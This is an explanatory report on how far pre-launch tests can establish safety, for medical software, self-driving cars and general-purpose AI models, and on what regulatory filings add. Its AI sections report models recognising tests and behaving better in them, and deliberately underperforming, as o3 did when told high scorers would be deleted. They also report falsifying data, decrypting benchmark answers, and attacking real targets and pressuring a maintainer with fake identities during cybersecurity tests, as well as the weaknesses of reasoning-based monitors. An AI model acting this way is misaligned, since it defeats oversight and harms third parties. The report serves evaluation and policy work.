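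A very small test can be informative when the harm is common. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at certain doses. Suppose researchers add a second drug to protect patients' hearing. If seven patients take both drugs and none loses any hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is now below 31%, because at a 31% rate all seven would avoid hearing loss only about 7% of the time.

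The bound depends on several assumptions that a maker can break without meaning to. The cases have to be independent. If 3,000 scans come from 300 patients, with ten nearly identical scans each, the test may provide little more evidence than 300 independent scans, and the bound is then closer to 1 in 100. The cases also have to represent those the product will handle in use. Finally, the product has to behave in the test as it does elsewhere, which isn't certain for general-purpose models that can detect when they are being tested.

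Someone also has to notice each failure. When researchers report that "no serious adverse effects were seen", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long they looked.

A maker can also undermine the result by testing repeatedly. A product that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure, but if the maker runs 14 such tests and submits only the best, the chance that at least one is free of failures is about even. Fixing the failures and repeating the test on the same cases has a similar effect, because the maker has then fitted the product to those cases. An authority therefore has good reason to ask for the test plan in advance and for all the results.

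Only relevant cases count towards the sample size. To put an upper limit on how often X-ray software misses collapsed lungs, a tester needs scans that show a collapsed lung. If 2% of a hospital's scans show one, finding 3,000 of them means going through 150,000 scans. The same applies to groups of patients. If a test on 3,000 people, including 150 children, finds no failures, the failure rate among children could still be 2%.

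VUNO's software missed 11 of 242 collapsed lungs, or 4.5%. A similar calculation gives an upper bound of about 7% for the true miss rate, which is precise enough to be useful. The company needed only a few hundred scans because misses were fairly common.

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

Fatal crashes are much harder to test for. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing three by the human rate.

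Estimating the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the count. At the death rate of human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take even more.

| What the test should establish | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
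|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles. These figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock assume the human rate is known and constant.

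Kalra (2016) notes in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a company with that many cars on public roads has, for most purposes, already launched its product.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the minimum, and had done so while carrying passengers. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that the cars were as safe as human drivers at avoiding deaths. Waymo calls its road data "retrospective validation" and relies on a safety case to decide when its cars are ready.

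The evidence on less severe crashes is much better. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in five metropolitan areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied 50 million of the company's miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), had to compare companies' federal crash reports with state records of police reports, and the two sources follow different rules.

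The argument about miles gives strong reason to doubt that a road test can determine the risk of death before launch. But a few million miles can reveal a car that often injures people, so the argument is a much weaker reason not to test.

### Software that must almost never fail

Some software has to be far more reliable than a human driver. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every ten billion hours on average. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

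Testers can sometimes speed this up by feeding a program its inputs one after another. This saves no time with a flight control program, which already handles ten or more inputs a second, but it helps with a program that normally handles one input a day. Butler and Finelli calculate that such a program would need only 1.32 years of testing to reach the same standard if each input took a tenth of a second.

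X-ray software can read stored scans much faster than a hospital produces them, but somebody has to supply the correct answers for the test. To show that the software misses fewer than one collapsed lung in a million, the maker would have to find three million scans of collapsed lungs and have them labeled. If three radiologists each spent a minute on every scan, the labeling would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person.

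Testers could also keep fixing faults and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% between the removal of the first fault and the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target for the ten-hour flight, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

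*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing and fixing a program improves it more slowly over time. Testers tend to meet the faults that cause frequent failures first. Once they have fixed those, the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the maker can't assume that the latest version is the safest.

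Engineers often make up for unreliable parts by using several. Three teams could each write a version of a program, and the system could follow the majority. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century and probably never see a joint failure.

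The same caution applies to a hospital that buys a second X-ray program to check the first, because a collapsed lung too faint for one program to detect is probably difficult for the other.

### What other evidence can add

A tester rarely starts with no knowledge of a product. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new data, to calculate how much prior knowledge matters. If an observer knew nothing about a program beforehand and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To conclude after the same test that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, the observer would essentially have to believe that before the test.

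They then look for evidence that could justify so strong a belief.

- **The maker's record.** If a company's last ten products all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. This is encouraging for an ordinary product but far from enough for an aircraft. It also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.
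- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can show that a program matches its formal specification, but the specification may be wrong about the world. With X-ray software, there is the further problem that nobody can write an exact definition of how a collapsed lung looks in every image.
- **Small changes to a trusted design.** A maker can keep most of a product that has worked well for years. This helps if the parts affect one another in simple ways, which is often untrue of large programs.

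Combining these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one kind alone, but Littlewood and Strigini don't expect a dramatic improvement. They accept that a program can be this reliable. Some telephone switches, for example, met very demanding targets for years. But they argue that nobody could have known this before the switches had been in use for a long time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question about 20 years later and found that their main argument still held. Cheap computing had made it possible to simulate very long tests, but doubts about the simulator's model of the world and the method for checking the software's outputs now limited what those tests could show. A self-driving car company, for example, can simulate billions of miles but will see only the hazards that its simulator can produce. Littlewood and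 Strigini also rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software, because a simple program that shuts down a reactor is easier to vouch for than an air traffic control system.

The most practical answer may be to avoid needing such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to have a separate safety system. A similar principle applies to software that flags urgent X-rays, because a radiologist eventually reads the scans it fails to flag. This safeguard stops working if radiologists come to trust the software and look less carefully at the scans it hasn't flagged.

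### When the users differ from the test set

Two figures usually summarise a test of diagnostic software: sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Suppose X-ray software scores 90% on both, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital where 20% are ill | Hospital where 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
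| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (about 16%) |

The software is equally accurate in both hospitals, but in the second about five in six of its alarms are false, so radiologists there may start to ignore them.

A maker's test set can contain a larger share of patients with a condition than a hospital sees, so the software's flags can be right more often in the test than in use. About a third of the scans in VUNO's test for collapsed lungs showed one, which gave the company enough cases to measure how many the software missed. In that test, 93% of the flags were right. If only 2% of a hospital's scans showed a collapsed lung, about 35% of the flags would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. A hospital can do this calculation before buying the software if it knows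 how common the condition is among its own patients.

Sensitivity can change too, and that is harder to predict. Suppose the software finds 98% of large collapses and 70% of small ones. On a test set in which 90% of the collapses are large, it finds about 95% overall. At a hospital where half are small, it finds 84%. If the maker reported only the overall figure, the hospital would have no reason to expect the drop. Reporting results separately for each kind of case would help, but only for differences the maker has thought of.

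The safety of driverless cars can also vary by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports the insurance institute's finding that Waymo's cars had a crash rate 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. An authority that had seen only the Phoenix figures would have overestimated the cars' safety advantage in San Francisco.

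### What a test can and cannot guarantee

The National Research Council, which advises the US government, points out in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. It therefore asks makers to state exactly what they claim. A test before launch can support only fairly modest claims.

| What an authority may want to know | What a test before launch can show |
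|---|---|
| Does the product have a known, gross defect? | A good test can rule this out. Software that misses half of all collapsed lungs will fail almost any test that includes them. |
| How well does it perform? | A measured result, with a margin of error, for one version under stated conditions |
| Has it become worse since launch? | Nothing yet, but the result is a baseline for later comparison |
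| Does it have rare, serious failures? | Only that they are probably less frequent than about 3/n |
| Will it work in a new setting? | Little, unless the setting resembles the test |
| Can people misuse it? | Some of the ways they can, but not that there are no others |
| What will happen when millions use it? | The failures to expect if the measured rate holds, but not how people and other systems will respond |

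A test before launch gives hospitals a baseline for judging whether the number of cases a product later misses is normal. If a hospital checks 200 collapsed lungs and finds that VUNO's software missed 30, the hospital can tell that something has changed, because the original test implies about nine misses.

The 3/n bound doesn't hold for misuse, because people who misuse a product don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one request in ten million leads a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary users would seldom make that request, and a test of 3,000 typical requests would almost certainly miss it. But someone who discovers it can repeat it at will and tell others. Deliberately searching for such requests works better than random sampling, but if testers find none, that is only weak evidence that a more patient attacker would also fail.

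Wide use of a product can create harms that don't appear in any single case. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can try elsewhere, but if most employers in the area use the same software, the same mistake may shut that person out of all of them. Testing the software on more applicants would measure its error rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal this harm.

### How a required minimum is set

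Someone has to decide what test result is good enough. One way is to compare the product with what people already use. The FDA does this when it compares a device with its predicate, and proposals to allow self-driving cars on the road once they are safer than human drivers take the same approach. But human drivers have improved. Kalra and Paddock report that deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car only slightly safer than the drivers of 1994 would have been far less safe than those of 2013. People also fail to report many crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

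Aircraft regulators start from the harm they are willing to accept. They usually require critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying over 30 years, this means about a 10% chance of one such failure. An aircraft has many critical systems, which helps explain why the limit for each is so strict. However, a minimum chosen this way may be sensible but impossible to verify.

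The authority must also decide how large the test should be and how many failures to allow. Suppose it wants to keep out X-ray software that misses 10% or more of collapsed lungs. A test with 29 collapsed lungs and no misses allowed would be enough, because software that misses 10% would pass less than 5% of the time. But good software that misses 5% would pass only 23% of the time. With 250 collapsed lungs and up to 16 misses allowed, software that misses 10% would pass about 3% of the time, and software that misses 5% would pass about 87% of the time. The larger test is better for patients and competent makers, but it costs more, and a small company may struggle to collect the scans.

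A higher minimum standard isn't always safer. Kalra calls widespread deployment "the true test" of self-driving cars and warns that standards may be so strict that the cars are never widely deployed. Like Wildavsky's argument about delay, Kalra's argument depends on someone noticing what goes wrong in use. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies, with rules that regulators design from the start to change as evidence comes in.

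A product can pass a test and still cause a lot of harm. If software is allowed to miss 10% of collapsed lungs, it could fail to flag up to ten in every 100. Whether that is acceptable depends on how soon a radiologist reads the scans it doesn't flag. The requirement may also leave out what matters most. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that a self-driving car could meet every American car standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because the standards mostly cover the vehicle itself.

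## Why tests of general-purpose AI models prove less

X-ray software is easier to test than a general-purpose model because it has a stated use, takes one kind of input and fails in ways doctors can agree on, such as not flagging a collapsed lung. People use the same chatbot to write code, ask about symptoms and plan holidays. They can type anything into it, and experts may disagree about whether an answer was harmful. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that reliable safety testing before deployment had become harder. One reason is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

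### Assumptions behind a clean result

A test of n cases without a failure suggests a failure rate below about 3/n, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for general-purpose models.

| Assumption | X-ray software | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The test cases resemble real use | The maker can collect scans from typical hospitals | Nobody can list the uses, and customers invent new ones |
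| The cases are independent | Each scan can come from a different patient | Hundreds of prompts may be variants of a few scenarios |
| The product behaves in the test as it does elsewhere | The software has no way to recognise a test | The model may recognise the test and act differently |
| Someone notices every failure | A later diagnosis can show what the software missed | A person or another model has to judge each answer |
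| The maker hasn't fitted the product to the test | The maker can keep new scans aside | The answers may be in the training data or on the web |

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model released in September 2026, illustrate the difficulty. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. Astra continued each task from a saved point, while another model imitated the software tools it used. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged none of Astra's actions as part of a wider harmful plan. By the 3/n rule, such plans should occur in fewer than about one task in 18,000, which still allows roughly 550 in ten million tasks.

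Even that bound applies only to coding tasks at OpenAI, and only if the monitor would have caught every such plan. The monitor relied on Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI found less revealing than Sol's. In 9.6% of the tasks, that reasoning showed that Astra suspected a test. The comparison between the two models is more trustworthy than the bound, because some of these weaknesses affect both models. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test.

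The result can also depend on how the testers word the task. In one of OpenAI's own tests, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. An authority cannot tell from these figures how often Astra will exceed its instructions in use, because customers will word theirs in many other ways.

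### Models that recognise a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to complete a real task or to assess an AI. Its score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

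Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would score the test transcript higher about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

Asking a model about tests may lead it to consider a possibility it would otherwise have ignored. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would recognise unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

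A model's written reasoning can show only the minimum number of tests it recognised, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

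Researchers have also tried to detect test awareness from a model's internal activity. To check these methods, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a § sign to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The experiment mostly concerns exam-like questions, since the sign appeared in nearly every answer to one general-knowledge test but in only 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests.

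Anthropic uses internal evidence of this kind in its audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how those choices changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much safer or more dangerous the model would be in real use.

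### What recognition does to the results

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, but recognises nine in ten test cases as tests and always behaves well in those. A test of 1,000 cases would show about five failures instead of 50. A larger test wouldn't correct this. With 100,000 cases, the testers would measure the failure rate more precisely, but they would still get about 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

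Experiments give mixed results on how much models change their behaviour when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one added line told Anthropic's models that they were in a test of their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single test environment. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that a similar note greatly reduced a bias in several models' answers. The paper concludes, reassuringly, that the models had not already assumed they were being tested, because the note should have made no difference if they had.

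Other work found smaller effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one group of researchers found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026), telling models about the test improved their behavior on two measures but made them slightly more likely to underperform on a third. In a test for dangerous abilities, underperforming would make a model look safer than it is.

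Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's cybersecurity challenge might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 12% figure would be much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test. AISI hasn't yet established how much this affected Astra's actions.

Evaluators already discount some good results because models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo, which had only three days with the model, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment (whether it pursues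 the goals its developers intended).

In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that the model had often recognised the tests, which were many variants of only three scenarios. An authority given only a pass mark could not know this, so it should also ask how often the model recognised the tests.

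### Why a low score sets no upper limit

A test of ability shows what the testers managed to get a model to do. If the model fails, it may be incapable of the task, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. When EvalDetectBench asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind transcripts from two well-known tests, the model classed at most 5% as tests. When EvalDetectBench asked where the same transcripts came from, the model classed more than 89% as tests. A tester who had tried only the first question would have badly underestimated the model's ability to recognize tests.

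Testers can also run out of hard tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit. METR (2026) based its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

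People who use a model after release may get it to do things it didn't do in testing, because they try more times. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure, but a user who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success.

New tools can make an even bigger difference. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish the task about 12% of the time. A checking tool that raises its accuracy to 99% per step would increase the success rate to 82%. The developer may not have changed the model, so a rule that requires new tests only for a new model would not apply.

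A model may also fail on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected by the company's monitors. This doesn't mean that Astra would underperform unprompted, but it weakens the argument that someone would notice if it did.

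Scores can also be too high. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. Those scores overstated its research skills, though the cases showed an ability the test wasn't designed to measure.

### Harm during testing

On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in a routine cybersecurity test had been targeting real people and organisations. The test involved 122 runs of seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.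 AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

Seven weeks earlier, at the launch of Mythos 5, Anthropic had reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in its own assessment. The system card also warned that the model often recognised when it was being tested and didn't always say so. After the disclosures about this and other cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low".

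It is unclear whether the agent identified its targets as real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent described the website it was using as "genuinely real", but the agent seems to have classed the developers there as part of the test.

AISI's initial analysis of this question was mixed. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up study AISI published on 23 October, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the open-source project. In its own investigation, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests aimed at the recklessness and biased reasoning seen in the incidents, so tests can detect the problem, at least when someone knows what to look for. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause, but it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models over time.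 Because its newest model also recognises tests more often, it's hard to know how much of that improvement would carry over to real use.

Other tests in 2026 did more damage. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* lists that attack alongside Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had hacked three companies. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5 when AISI tested it, but nobody could buy the configuration that AISI used. A law whose duties begin when a product is placed on the market would not cover this kind of harm, because a model can act on the outside world while its developer or an evaluator is still testing it. AISI has responded by restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent's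 actions during a test.

### Dangers that tests have found in time

A test gives much stronger evidence when it finds a dangerous ability than when it doesn't. If a model breaks into a well-protected system during a test, it has that ability, whether or not it detected the test.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case in which such a finding changed a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported "a striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. Executive Order 14409 allows early access for the same reason. By June, Anthropic was ready to release a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards.

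Anthropic still separates its strongest models in this way. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, but the public version has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to the other. The April restriction also shows how much depended on the company's own judgment, since no authority ordered it.

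After testing Astra, OpenAI strengthened the model's safeguards before release instead of restricting the release. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from recently disclosed flaws. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers. In a separate test run by experts, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability.

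### Making tests more realistic

Test designers are trying to give models fewer clues that they are being tested. OpenAI's simulation used real past tasks partly for this reason, and Astra mentioned a test far less often there than in Apollo's scenarios. When another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. But a simulation built from past tasks can't include uses that customers haven't yet invented.

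Another approach is to change the model's internal activity during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reviews an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators can use this method only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. Donnelly and colleagues' results also suggest that, with current methods, evaluators would struggle to confirm that a model no longer recognised the test.

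## What submitting results to an authority adds

Submitting a test result to an authority changes how other people can use it, but doesn't make the test better. If a chatbot recognised most of its tests as tests and behaved well in them, the submitted failure rate will be as misleading as it was in the company's own records.

### What an authority gains from a file

Submitting test results commits the maker to a claim. A company that has reported a low miss rate for its X-ray software can't later say everyone knew the software missed one collapsed lung in ten.

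Filing also makes lying riskier. A company that submits a 510(k) in the United States must state that its data are truthful and that it has omitted no material fact, and lying to a federal agency is a crime. Under the AI Act, a company that answers an authority's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

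An authority with files from many makers can compare them. Before refusing the Harrison.ai petition, the FDA reviewed past submissions and found how common faulty performance tests were, which no single maker could have discovered. Putting submissions on hold also let the FDA ask questions while the maker still needed the agency's decision.

An investigator who suspects that a product has become worse since release needs to know how well it worked at first, in which version and on what kind of cases. The maker could supply these figures later, but by then it would have a reason to pick the most convenient ones.

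The commitment, the threat of penalties and the baseline are useful even if nobody reads the file when it arrives. But the authority needs staff to compare products and ask questions, so a law that requires filing without funding reviewers will help later investigators but is unlikely to catch a problem before release.

### How a truthful file can mislead

Suppose a company tests its X-ray software on 100 collapsed lungs at each of four hospitals. The software finds 97, 95, 88 and 80 of them, or 90% overall. If the company reports only the results from the first two hospitals, it can truthfully claim that the software found 96% of collapsed lungs there.

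A company can get a similar effect by choosing an easy test. For example, GPT-6 Astra stayed within bounds far more often in AISI's cybersecurity challenges when the instructions were stricter. A developer that ran only the version with stricter instructions could submit the better result without saying anything false.

A company might also describe its software as suitable only for adults in emergency departments, and test it only on them, while expecting hospitals to use it on every ward. It can claim trade secrecy to withhold the details that would expose any of these choices.

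| How the file misleads | Duty that addresses it | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The maker chooses easy tests | Use tests that the authority or a standard specifies | Nobody may know the right tests for a new kind of product |
| It reports only favourable results | File the test plan in advance, then all the results | The maker can run informal trials before it files the plan |
| It words the intended use narrowly | Assess foreseeable misuse, as the AI Act requires for high-risk systems | Customers may find uses that nobody foresaw |
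| It withholds details as confidential | Give the authority an unredacted copy | The public still can't check the evidence |

An authority that reviews a developer's argument can find faults it would miss if it checked only whether the conclusion was right. METR's outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and choice of answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion.

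METR needed more than the published file to do this work. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence it had kept from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report.

Anthropic's August report shows how a public version can leave out doubt. In it, the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the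 models was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. If so, penalties for false statements have little effect, because a vague statement is hard to prove false. An authority can partly solve this by requiring companies to state which version they tested, how many cases they tested it on, how many failed, and what result would have stopped the release.

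### What public summaries of AI medical devices leave out

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each device it authorises. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for all 691 AI devices that the agency listed as cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Six researchers extracted the data using a shared codebook, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. The team also searched for related journal articles and linked each device to the FDA's databases of harmful events and recalls.

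| Information | Summaries without it | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 368 | 53.3% |
| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 386 | 55.9% |
| Number of test sites | 564 | 81.6% |
| Sensitivity | 525 | 76.0% |
| Specificity | 539 | 78.0% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 496 | 71.8% |
| Assessment of bias between groups | 631 | 91.3% |
| Demographic characteristics of the people studied | 660 | 95.5% |

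(The article's opening summary gives 385 devices without a training sample size, but 368 matches its table and its percentage.)

Where the summaries did describe the evidence, it was often limited. Only six of the 368 devices with a stated study design had data from a randomised trial, and three of the 691 summaries reported patient outcomes such as survival. The median sample size was 300, which is too small to rule out rare failures.

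Reporting improved in some respects. Among devices cleared from 2021 onwards, 19.3% had a bias assessment, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones, and the share with efficacy results rose from 23.8% to 35.8%. But the share with results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

These figures cover only what the public can read, and the FDA may have seen much more. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may omit information the maker submitted, though they expect it to include most data on efficacy and safety. Their method can't distinguish a company that never assessed bias from one that sent the FDA an assessment left out of the summary. The study is therefore weak evidence that the FDA clears devices without knowing how the makers tested them. The agency also puts submissions on hold over faulty tests, which suggests that its reviewers look closely at at least some products.

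The gaps still matter to hospitals because about three-quarters of the summaries omit the sensitivity that a hospital would need as a baseline, and most don't show whether the test included patients like its own. The FDA could ask the maker for these facts during the review, while a hospital has to hope the maker will share them or require them as a condition of buying. Publishing a standard table of results with each clearance would take little extra work, because the maker has usually calculated them already.

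### Three ways to check a file

An authority that doesn't want to rely on the maker's account can repeat the tests, require an audit by an accredited third party, or have evaluators work inside the company.

| Way to check | Access needed | Staff needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
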